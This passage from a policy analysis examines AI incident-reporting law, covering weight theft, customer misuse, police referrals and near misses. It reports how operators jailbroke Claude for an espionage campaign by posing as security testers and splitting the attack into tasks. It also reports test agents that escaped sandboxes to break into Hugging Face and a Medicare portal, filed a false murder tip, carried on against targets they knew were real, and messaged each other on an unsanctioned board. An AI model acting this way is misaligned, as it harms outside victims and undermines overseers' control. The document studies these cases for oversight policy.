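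The word "confirmed" is a bigger problem because it benefits companies with poor logs. A company that keeps no traffic records can never confirm that anyone copied its model. Reasonable belief would be a better trigger. A developer should also have to report access to weights if it still can't rule out copying after 14 days. That rule would eventually cover the first of Fir's three cases, though it would also produce some false alarms.

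A notice could expose a weakness, because Fir may not have closed the thief's route within the first 72 hours. A state portal that collected such details from every developer would also be an attractive target for the same foreign state. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is also useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors. Fir's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep the notice vague.

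Most of this risk comes from technical detail that the first notice doesn't need. Fir could name the model, give the date, and say whether the stolen copy seems complete and what the model can do. After closing the route the thieves used, Fir could explain it in a later report, sent through a more secure channel if a foreign state was involved. New York's form already requires only a short description, so the legislature could add theft to the list of incidents without requiring developers to describe their defenses.

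The case for the broader rule is strong, but it depends on who receives the notices. A state emergency office can do little with news of a foreign theft except pass it on, while federal agencies have the intelligence and contacts to act. The FRONTIER Act's plan to send these notices to the Commerce Department is therefore better than 50 state versions of the same duty, as long as Commerce quickly shares them with the agencies that investigate foreign hackers.

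## Deciding whether misuse by customers must be reported

A developer suffers a breach when a thief copies its model's weights. If a paying customer uses the model to write ransomware, however, the login is valid, the service works as sold, and the victim is usually a stranger to the developer.

The developer also sees only part of what a user does. It can read the conversation, but it often can't tell whether the user ran the code. OpenAI has noted that hostile groups may use different AI models at different stages of one operation. A ban can also come too late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a subscriber who used Claude, the company's model, to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban ended the design work but not the platform, which runs on other models on local machines.

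### Why cybersecurity rules rarely apply

The SEC's Item 1.05 covers threats to a company's own information and the systems it uses. A customer who asks a chatbot for ransomware endangers somebody else's systems, so the developer doesn't have to file a report. The victim may have to file one, but probably won't know that the attacker used AI.

New York's Part 500 comes closer to covering misuse by customers, because its definition of a cybersecurity event includes an attempt to "misuse" an information system. But whether an event must be reported depends mostly on harm to the firm itself, so a similar rule for AI developers would still miss most customer misuse.

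Stolen accounts are the main exception. Anthropic found that criminals had taken a company's AI access key during one intrusion and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The theft of the key was a breach of that company's security, and the attacks that followed were misuse of the model. A developer that finds such a case should tell the key's owner, which may have to file its own notice.

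### Four questions under the state laws

Under the state laws, misuse is normally reportable only if it counts as harm from a catastrophic risk. The other kinds of critical safety incident concern model weights, loss of control, and models that deceive their developer. The New York State Legislature's definitions can be reduced to four questions, and a developer that can firmly answer "no" to any of the first three does not have to file a notice on this ground.

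1. *Did harm occur?* A frightening conversation isn't harm, and neither is a plan that the user abandoned.
2. *Did the harm reach the catastrophic scale?* It must come from a single incident, so a developer has to decide whether 40 frauds by one gang are one incident or 40. Shared planning and tools point to one.
3. *Did the model materially contribute, in one of the listed ways?* For misuse, these are expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.
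4. *Was the information available elsewhere?* The Act excludes risk from a model's output if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. A rival chatbot's answer doesn't count as such a source. The exclusion covers only information, so it is no help to a developer whose model carried out the attack itself.

The second question rules out ordinary crime. Sophia (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that a dating scam run with ChatGPT probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Even if 500 victims a month each lost $2,000, total losses would take more than 80 years to reach $1 billion.

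The third question has an odd result when a hacker watches every step of an AI-assisted attack. The attack then has meaningful human oversight, so the developer is less likely to have to report it. The legislature was evidently thinking of autonomous models, but the victims lose the same data whether or not a human oversees the attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

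The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its output included some made-up results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check it.

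Humans chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review.

If the same thing happened in New York in 2027, with a model above the computing threshold, the developer would have no report to file, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the harm reached $1 billion in damage. If the stolen secrets were worth that much, the duty to report would depend on whether human oversight was meaningful. The developer could say that the operators controlled every important decision. The attorney general could reply that ten minutes of approval after four hours of unsupervised work isn't meaningful oversight. The developer's argument seems slightly better, because the humans could have stopped each attack before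 it began, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument to withhold a notice.

The deception doesn't create a separate incident either. Users deceived the model, whereas the Act covers a model that deceives its developer.

The EU's code is more likely to require a report. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which can be read to include a cyberattack carried out with the model, at least if the attack has a connection to Europe. Anthropic's investigation took ten days, so a first report would have been due about halfway through it.

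Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, told affected organizations and coordinated with authorities it did not name. No state law required it to do this, but the public can't check how soon it told each victim.

### A user whom the developer blocks before acting

A user of Ginkgo, an invented frontier developer, spends three weeks asking its model about a dangerous virus. The user splits the work across many sessions and describes it as vaccine research. Experts later judge that the answers gave substantial help toward a biological weapon. On the 22nd day a safety filter blocks a request, and Ginkgo's staff read the history and ban the account. As far as anyone knows, the user has made nothing.

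| Question | Espionage campaign | Ginkgo's user |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | Yes, at a handful of organizations | No |
| Was it catastrophic in scale? | No sign of it | No harm to measure |
| Did the model contribute in a listed way? | It contributed heavily, but humans approved the main steps | Yes, if the help was expert-level |
| Was the information public? | Largely irrelevant, since the model acted | Some facts were, but advice tailored to the user's own experiments probably wasn't |
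| Notice due in New York? | No | No |

New York, California and Illinois would not require Ginkgo to report this case. The 24-hour warning doesn't apply, because it also requires a critical safety incident to have happened. Ginkgo's quarterly summaries wouldn't include the case either, because they cover only its internal use of models. Ginkgo should still call the FBI. It should also check its public claims about biological safeguards, because a statement that its model gives no such help would now be false.

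The 2025 version of New York's law might have covered this case as a critical failure of safety controls. Representative Moran's bill would probably cover it, because the answers are evidence that the model can speed up weapons development.

If the user finished the work with another company's model and injured 60 people, Ginkgo would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that its own answers had contributed materially. By then the notice would mainly help investigators reconstruct what happened.

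Real cases are less clear than this one. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five in which biologists used Claude for research that could also support weapons development. In one, a filter blocked work on a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI developers and government authorities. The platform's operator was back within days and later used more permissive models for the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

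A block by one developer therefore doesn't stop a determined user, which is the best reason to require a report before anyone is hurt. But Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm, and the same experiments could help design vaccines. A reporting duty that required proof of bad intent would miss the most skilled users, because they don't state their purpose.

### What developers report voluntarily

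Developers disclose selected cases of misuse in threat reports, which are meant to help other companies recognize the same methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) covers a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs fraudulently, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. The 2026 edition covers seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases, so readers cannot calculate a rate of misuse from them.

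Referrals to police concern individual users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure as of April. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the most serious cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time.

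OpenAI's referrals have risen sharply. The company used to make about 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* summarizes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's count of more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. That annual rate is over 25 times the earlier one, even taking 30 a year as the baseline. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals exposed a real danger.

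Anthropic seems to have published no threshold for reporting users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two such reports within six weeks and criticizes the company for having no public standard for either. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

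| Developer and period | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, typical year before the change | Police referrals | About 15 to 30 |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | Police referrals | More than 200 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Child-safety reports | 126,597 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Child-safety reports | 15,079 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Banned accounts | 11.4 million |

The last three figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and from Anthropic (2026). The child-safety reports are so numerous partly because federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it. Many of these images are also much easier to identify than a murder plan because software can match them against a database of known ones. OpenAI also notes that one user can generate several reports.

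### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

The company has confirmed this. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and that staff then considered a referral. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", so they banned the account and took no further action. After the police named the killer, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the first account under its current criteria.

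About a dozen employees had discussed the conversations, which described gun violence over several days, and some wanted to alert the authorities, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. A referral might not have prevented the attack, since local police already knew the killer, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once temporarily removed guns from it. But a referral would have given them evidence of violent thinking that they don't seem to have had.

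Another referral does appear to have worked. In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI told the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said that he owned no guns, so he might not have carried out the threat.

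None of the state AI laws would have required a report about Tumbler Ridge, even after eight deaths. Families and survivors are instead asking the courts to find that OpenAI should have called the police. They filed seven lawsuits in April and 30 more in September, according to The New York Times (2026). A ruling in their favor could create a duty to report that no legislature has written, without a defined threshold or deadline.

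### The suspicious activity report

Banks have long had to report customers' misuse of their services, even when the services themselves work normally. A bank must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. It must file even if no crime has been proved and no one has been harmed. For money transmitters, the dollar threshold is generally $2,000.

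The report is due within 30 calendar days of the bank first detecting facts that may justify one, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately. The bank can't tell the customer about the report, and leaking a report is a crime. Federal law protects the bank from civil lawsuits over what it reports.

This reporting model fits misuse much better than a breach notice does, because suspicion is enough to trigger a report and one agency can combine reports from several institutions. If Ginkgo's user had split the work evenly among three developers, each would have seen only a third of it.

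But banks, money transmitters, securities firms, casinos and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks a fine for failing to report a criminal and faces almost no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, so it files when in doubt. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) uses an economic model to show that raising fines can make reporting less useful, because investigators can no longer tell which reports the banks consider serious.

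A typical report draws no follow-up from law enforcement, but the collection as a whole helps investigators who already have a name. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That understates their use, since investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. In a Government Accountability Office survey published in 2020, more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those include routine reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicious activity.

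Regulators have recently tried to cut low-value work. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies clarified that a transaction close to the $10,000 cash-reporting limit isn't suspicious for that reason alone, and that banks don't have to document every decision not to file. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting institutions concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. FinCEN concedes in the proposal that no institution can detect every illicit transaction, and banks with established programs would generally face significant action only for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

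The proposal does not change the duty to file. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, lists reporting requirements and transparency about how law enforcement uses the reports among the reforms still to come. Comments closed on June 9, and Paul Weiss notes that the changes would take effect 12 months after a final rule, so they can't apply before mid-2027. Investment advisers' duty to file has been postponed to January 1, 2028, according to the text on govinfo.

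### What such a rule would mean for one billion users

Suppose Ginkgo has one billion weekly users and must report anyone it suspects of planning serious violence. Its software flags one user in 10,000, or 100,000 people a week. Suppose 2,000 of them are dangerous and the other 98,000 are novelists, worried parents, angry teenagers and others who will never hurt anyone. At these invented rates, the software wrongly flags fewer than one harmless user in 10,000, but false alarms still outnumber real ones by 49 to 1 because dangerous users are so rare.

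If Ginkgo forwarded every flag, it would file 5.2 million reports a year, more than all American financial institutions together filed in 2023. It therefore needs people to review them. At ten minutes per case, the work takes about 16,700 hours a week, or roughly 480 full-time reviewers. The number of reports then depends on how cautious those reviewers are:

| Reviewers' approach | Dangerous users reported each week | Harmless users reported each week | Reports a year | Share that are correct |
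|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,600 | 980 | About 134,000 | 62% |
| Moderate | 1,800 | 4,900 | About 348,000 | 27% |
| Defensive, for fear of fines | 1,900 | 19,600 | About 1.1 million | 9% |

If Ginkgo moved from the strict approach to the defensive one, it would report 300 more dangerous people a week and 18,620 more harmless ones, or about 62 harmless people for each extra dangerous one. Some of those 300 might be planning a school shooting, so the change isn't obviously wrong. But the police would receive more than 21,000 reports a week and would have to find the 1,900 about dangerous people.

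Nobody outside the companies knows the error rates. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, which is 0.4% of bans and 11% of appeals. These bans include minor violations and users in unsupported countries, and many people never appeal, so neither percentage is much help in estimating the error rate for threats of violence.

A dollar threshold excludes millions of small bank transactions before anyone reads them, but conversations have no dollar amount to filter by. Legislators would have to define the threshold by the kind of harm and decide who sorts the reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, already treats sorting incident information as one of the state's main choices, even though the current duty will produce very few reports.

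### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell a diary or a therapist. If they know that a stranger may read a dark thought and call the police, some will stop asking for help. OpenAI's 2025 statement that it might report users to police provoked anger, which Al-Sibai describes in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. OpenAI has also argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. At Ginkgo, even the strict approach would expose about 51,000 harmless users to that risk each year, counting repeat reports separately.

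Defenders of reporting can point out that therapists in California have had a duty, since a 1976 decision of the state's Supreme Court, to take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. Many other states have similar rules. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that Canadians expect companies to escalate credible warning signs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). However, a reviewer with ten minutes and a transcript may not be able to tell a threat from fiction because, unlike a therapist, the reviewer doesn't know the person and can't ask follow-up questions.

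A stronger reply is that developers already scan conversations and call the police, under rules they write and can change. A law could narrow this practice as well as extend it, for example by requiring human review before any report, limiting what the police may do with the transcript, and making the agency delete reports that prove unfounded. Copying the banking system's secrecy would be unwise, because people can't correct a mistaken report they never learn about.

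Compulsory scanning would also raise a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a statute forced developers to search every conversation, a court might treat them as agents of the government and exclude the evidence they found. Congress avoided this in the child-safety law by requiring providers to report what they find but not to look for it. The same approach would work here, although it would give developers a reason to stop looking. No rule for developers would cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody else reads the conversations.

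The case for compulsory reporting is strongest for users like Ginkgo's, who receive substantial help toward a weapon that could kill many people. Such cases should be rare, experts can review each one, and a federal agency could warn other developers before the user reaches them. The duty should depend on how much the model helped and should not require proof of intent. For threats of ordinary violence, legislators would do better to protect good-faith referrals from lawsuits and require developers to publish their referral criteria, referral counts and error rates. A broad duty backed by fines would push reviewers toward the bottom row of the table.

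## Deciding whether near misses and unauthorized agent actions must be reported

In 2026, developers had to explain not only customer misuse but also events that no user had asked for. During tests, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, entered an Australian government health portal and sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. These events seem to have injured nobody, so the state laws barely cover them.

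### Three kinds of event

Hazel, a fictional frontier developer, tests a coding agent in an environment that is supposed to have no internet access. The agent tries to log in to an outside server, but the firewall blocks the connection, making this a *blocked attempt*.

In another test, an engineer sets up the firewall wrongly and leaves internet access open for a week, but by luck the agent never uses it. This is a *harmless failure* of a safeguard.

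Later the same mistake happens again, and this time the agent gets into another company's database. This is an *unauthorized action*. Nobody is injured, but the other company has to change its passwords, check its records and perhaps notify its own regulator.

Blocked attempts and harmless failures are near misses. People often call unauthorized agent actions near misses too, because nobody was hurt, but a company whose database an agent accessed without permission would reasonably object to that label.

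The voluntary federal guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies issued on October 16 uses similar categories. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A "control near-miss" falls short of a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

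The guidance uses the word "uninstructed" to exclude actions that an adversary directed, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. But the word could also exclude other cases. If a developer tells an agent to break into a fictional company and the agent breaks into a real one, the developer could claim that it had instructed the attack and that only the target was wrong. Some of Anthropic's cases were very close to this.

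### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

The best-known incident began when OpenAI tested its agents' hacking ability. The company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an isolated computing environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

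Another OpenAI agent had already entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on June 18. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

Anthropic's first disclosure came on July 30. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the models with internet access. In the most serious case, a model took login credentials and accessed several hundred rows of an organization's data. In another, a model published harmful software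 that ran on 15 outside systems.

The company disclosed milder cases on October 9. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and performing practice tasks on random web pages when it submitted a made-up sighting in an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

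The day counts below run from the start of each event:

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Notice | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 (day 9) | European Commission, by July 21 (day 10) | July 21 (day 10) |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August (day 44–74) | Australian government, September 10 (day 84) | September (day 84–104, if after the notice) |
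| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | July 24 (day 85–114) | Victims, July 27 (day 88–117); European Commission, by July 30 | July 30 (day 91–120) |
| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 (day 72) | Police, October 7 (day 81) | October 9 (day 83) |

Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* quotes officials as saying that both companies informed the Commission before going public. The officials gave no dates.

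The reporting delay is hardest to calculate for 20 visa applications that a Claude model submitted to a live State Department website. Anthropic told the department on October 8, 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, which would be 403 to 433 days before the notice. Hoefer and TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* gives the month without a year. If it was August 2026, the delay would be 38 to 68 days, so anyone citing it should first confirm the year.

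Most of the delay in reporting these incidents came before the developers noticed them, so a 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have saved much less time than prompt detection. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", but the deadline would have brought their notice forward by only six days, from October 7 to October 1. The Australian government would have been notified one to five weeks earlier. Victims often don't notice the incidents either. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not detected the break-ins themselves.

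Anthropic found its July cases because OpenAI had disclosed its own. OpenAI published its account on July 21, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had identified all three break-ins, some of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. This is the best evidence so far that one developer's account of a failure helps another find its own.

### The clause on deceptive models

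No one was hurt in any of these incidents, as far as is known, and no loss came near $1 billion. The incidents could therefore be reportable only under the clause, found in all three state laws, on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. That clause excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this clause to the Hugging Face attack and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. California's law was the only one of the three in force at the time. Any report to California would be confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

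Arnold and Llerena find the deception hard to establish. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but perhaps they were just using every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. An unapproved channel certainly undermines a control, but it is deceptive only if the agents concealed it or misled OpenAI about it. The finding therefore strengthens the case for reporting but doesn't settle it.

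The exclusion for evaluations is sensible. If Hazel deliberately gives a model the chance to disable its monitor, to see whether it will, requiring a report of every success would punish Hazel for running the test. But OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. A developer might answer that hacking tests invite such conduct, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that these tests reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles. Still, a test that is likely to produce a behavior isn't necessarily designed to elicit it, and the developer's argument becomes very weak once an agent has left the test environment. Legislators could state expressly that the exclusion doesn't cover what an agent does outside the test environment.

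Arnold and Llerena consider the risk condition the hardest to meet. They argue that almost any gain in capability increases the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that a break-in with limited financial harm is far from mass casualties. This seems right if the clause asks whether the event itself made a catastrophe more likely. But "demonstrates" can also mean that the event need only reveal a higher risk than the developer had thought. On that reading, OpenAI's agents are a fairly good example, because they escaped an environment meant to hold them and carried out an attack without human direction. The statute lists both evasion of the developer's control and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as routes to catastrophe.

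A developer in OpenAI's position should probably file. The form is short and confidential, and wrongly deciding not to file could lead to a penalty. A developer that decides against filing should write down its answer on each condition and revisit those answers when new facts arrive. If New York's law had applied and METR's August 26 report had first given OpenAI a reasonable belief that its agents had deceived it, the notice would have been due on August 29.

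Anthropic's July cases fit the clause much less well. In four of the six test runs, a model recognized that its target was real and carried on. Its reasoning, which Anthropic could read, showed this. Another model suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic calls this pattern "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. This conduct is alarming in a system with access to other people's computers, but it doesn't deceive the developer.

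The false tip was aimed at the police, so it fails for the same reason. It might also fall outside the laws altogether. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and a small model may have used too little computing power to count as one. For the Medicare portal, the answer depends on whether the agent hid its actions from OpenAI, and the public accounts don't show that it did.

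More broadly, Arnold and Llerena argue that the clause gets the order backwards. An agency needs a report to work out whether a model was deceptive and how much risk it posed, yet the developer must report only if both are already established. This slightly overstates the problem in New York, where reasonable belief is enough, but the developer still has to form that belief about contested concepts.

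### What the EU rules cover

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026), published in Lawfare on October 19, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests instead that the Act may not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

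Both views are possible because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. If a break-in hurts nobody, the category of harm most likely to apply is "serious harm to property". Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, but the Act leaves open whether that was serious enough to qualify.

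The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, is clearer. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that fall under the Code's five-day deadline. OpenAI's deadline for reporting the Hugging Face incident was therefore July 25, which it met if its message to the Commission counted as a report. Anthropic's deadline for reporting its three break-ins was July 29, the day before it published.

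A future case could fall outside the EU rules if the developer had not signed the code, if the harm were too slight, as with the visa forms, or if the incident involved only an unreleased model. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The AI Office could argue that an escaped agent is plainly operating in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and a developer would say it had not planned one. Signatories could hardly rely on this argument, because the code also applies before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

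Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. A developer that reports one incident and not the next may be applying the threshold correctly, but outsiders can't check this while the threshold is so vague. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template but has not fully specified the criteria for a serious incident. In late November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

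| Event | New York and California | EU Act alone | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable, under the deception clause | Arguable, as harm to property | Yes, 5 days |
| Medicare portal | Only if the agent deceived OpenAI | Arguable | Probably, 5 days |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Probably not | Arguable | Probably, 5 days |
| Philadelphia tip | No | Probably not | Probably not |
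| Blocked attempt | Only if it meets the deception clause | No | No |
| Harmless failure of a safeguard | No | No | Probably not |

The New York column shows how the law would apply to the same facts after January 1, 2027.

The White House task force's October demand for immediate disclosure is broader than any of these rules, but PJ Media and TVN24 report that it included no penalty for failing to disclose. A careful developer will comply anyway, because the same officials can investigate that developer by other means.

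### How finance and aviation treat near misses

Banks face failed attacks every day, and under New York's Part 500 a firm rarely has to notify the Department of Financial Services of one that did no harm.

In published answers about the original 2017 rule, the department asked firms to report the few failed attacks that were especially serious. It suggested they consider whether stopping the attack had required exceptional attention from senior staff or extraordinary precautions, and said it did not intend to penalize honest judgments.

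This test would work quite well for AI developers, because it is easier to establish the size of a company's response than the size of the risk. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in July. After the October cases, it turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing. Both responses were exceptional, so both sets of cases would have met the test. The test's weakness is that a careless company that carried on as normal after an incident would have nothing to report.

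The EU's financial rule, DORA, keeps near misses voluntary. A bank may notify its supervisor of a significant cyber threat, but doesn't have to.

Aviation has much more experience with near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA has run the program since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

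A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a confidential account of what went wrong. At least two analysts read it, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing anything. The FAA can't use the report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still put the violation on record. But it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within 10 days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.

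NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns that these reports can't show how often a problem occurs, since people choose whether to file. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents separately, even if someone has already told NASA.

Several of these features would suit AI, the most useful being a recipient that can't punish the sender. New York's AI office would be a poor choice because it must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general. NIST can't fine anyone, and the October guidance already invites developers to send it accounts of near misses. The limits on aviation's protection would also suit AI, since a developer shouldn't be able to excuse a deliberate violation or an injury by reporting it.

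Anonymity would work much less well for AI developers than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone reading about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board would know which company was involved. Aviation's promise also protects individuals, whereas an AI report would normally come from a company. The FAA's separate program for airlines is a closer model for developers. Under that program, a company that promptly discloses its own violation, stops it and fixes the cause can generally avoid a civil penalty. The NASA system is a better model for individual employees, such as the engineer who misconfigured Hazel's firewall and is afraid to tell anyone.

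### Three designs for near-miss reporting

Legislators could require a notice for each event above a low threshold. At best, an agency would get comparable facts from every developer, including those that would rather not report, early enough to warn others. The main risk is that developers would flood the agency with trivial notices.

The number of notices depends almost entirely on whether blocked attempts count. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security vendor's executive, counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorized agent actions from four developers between July and October, while the executive's own tally is over 80. Those figures suggest 90 to 240 a year, though many of the events were older ones that developers had only just found. Blocked attempts could add many more, since Anthropic's September review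 alone scanned 481 million transcripts. Nobody has published how often transcripts contain a reportable attempt, but a rate of one in a million would mean 481 notices from that review, and one in 10,000 would mean 48,100.

Periodic confidential summaries would handle blocked attempts much better. Each quarter, a developer could report how many it recorded, out of how many runs, and which safeguards stopped them. Ten developers would produce 40 documents a year, few enough for specialists to read properly. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports for many events of this kind because staff could concentrate on fixing the problem first. The main failure they identify is that a developer required to summarize only what it happens to assess has a reason to assess less. New York's existing summaries have this flaw, so near-miss summaries would need minimum monitoring requirements.

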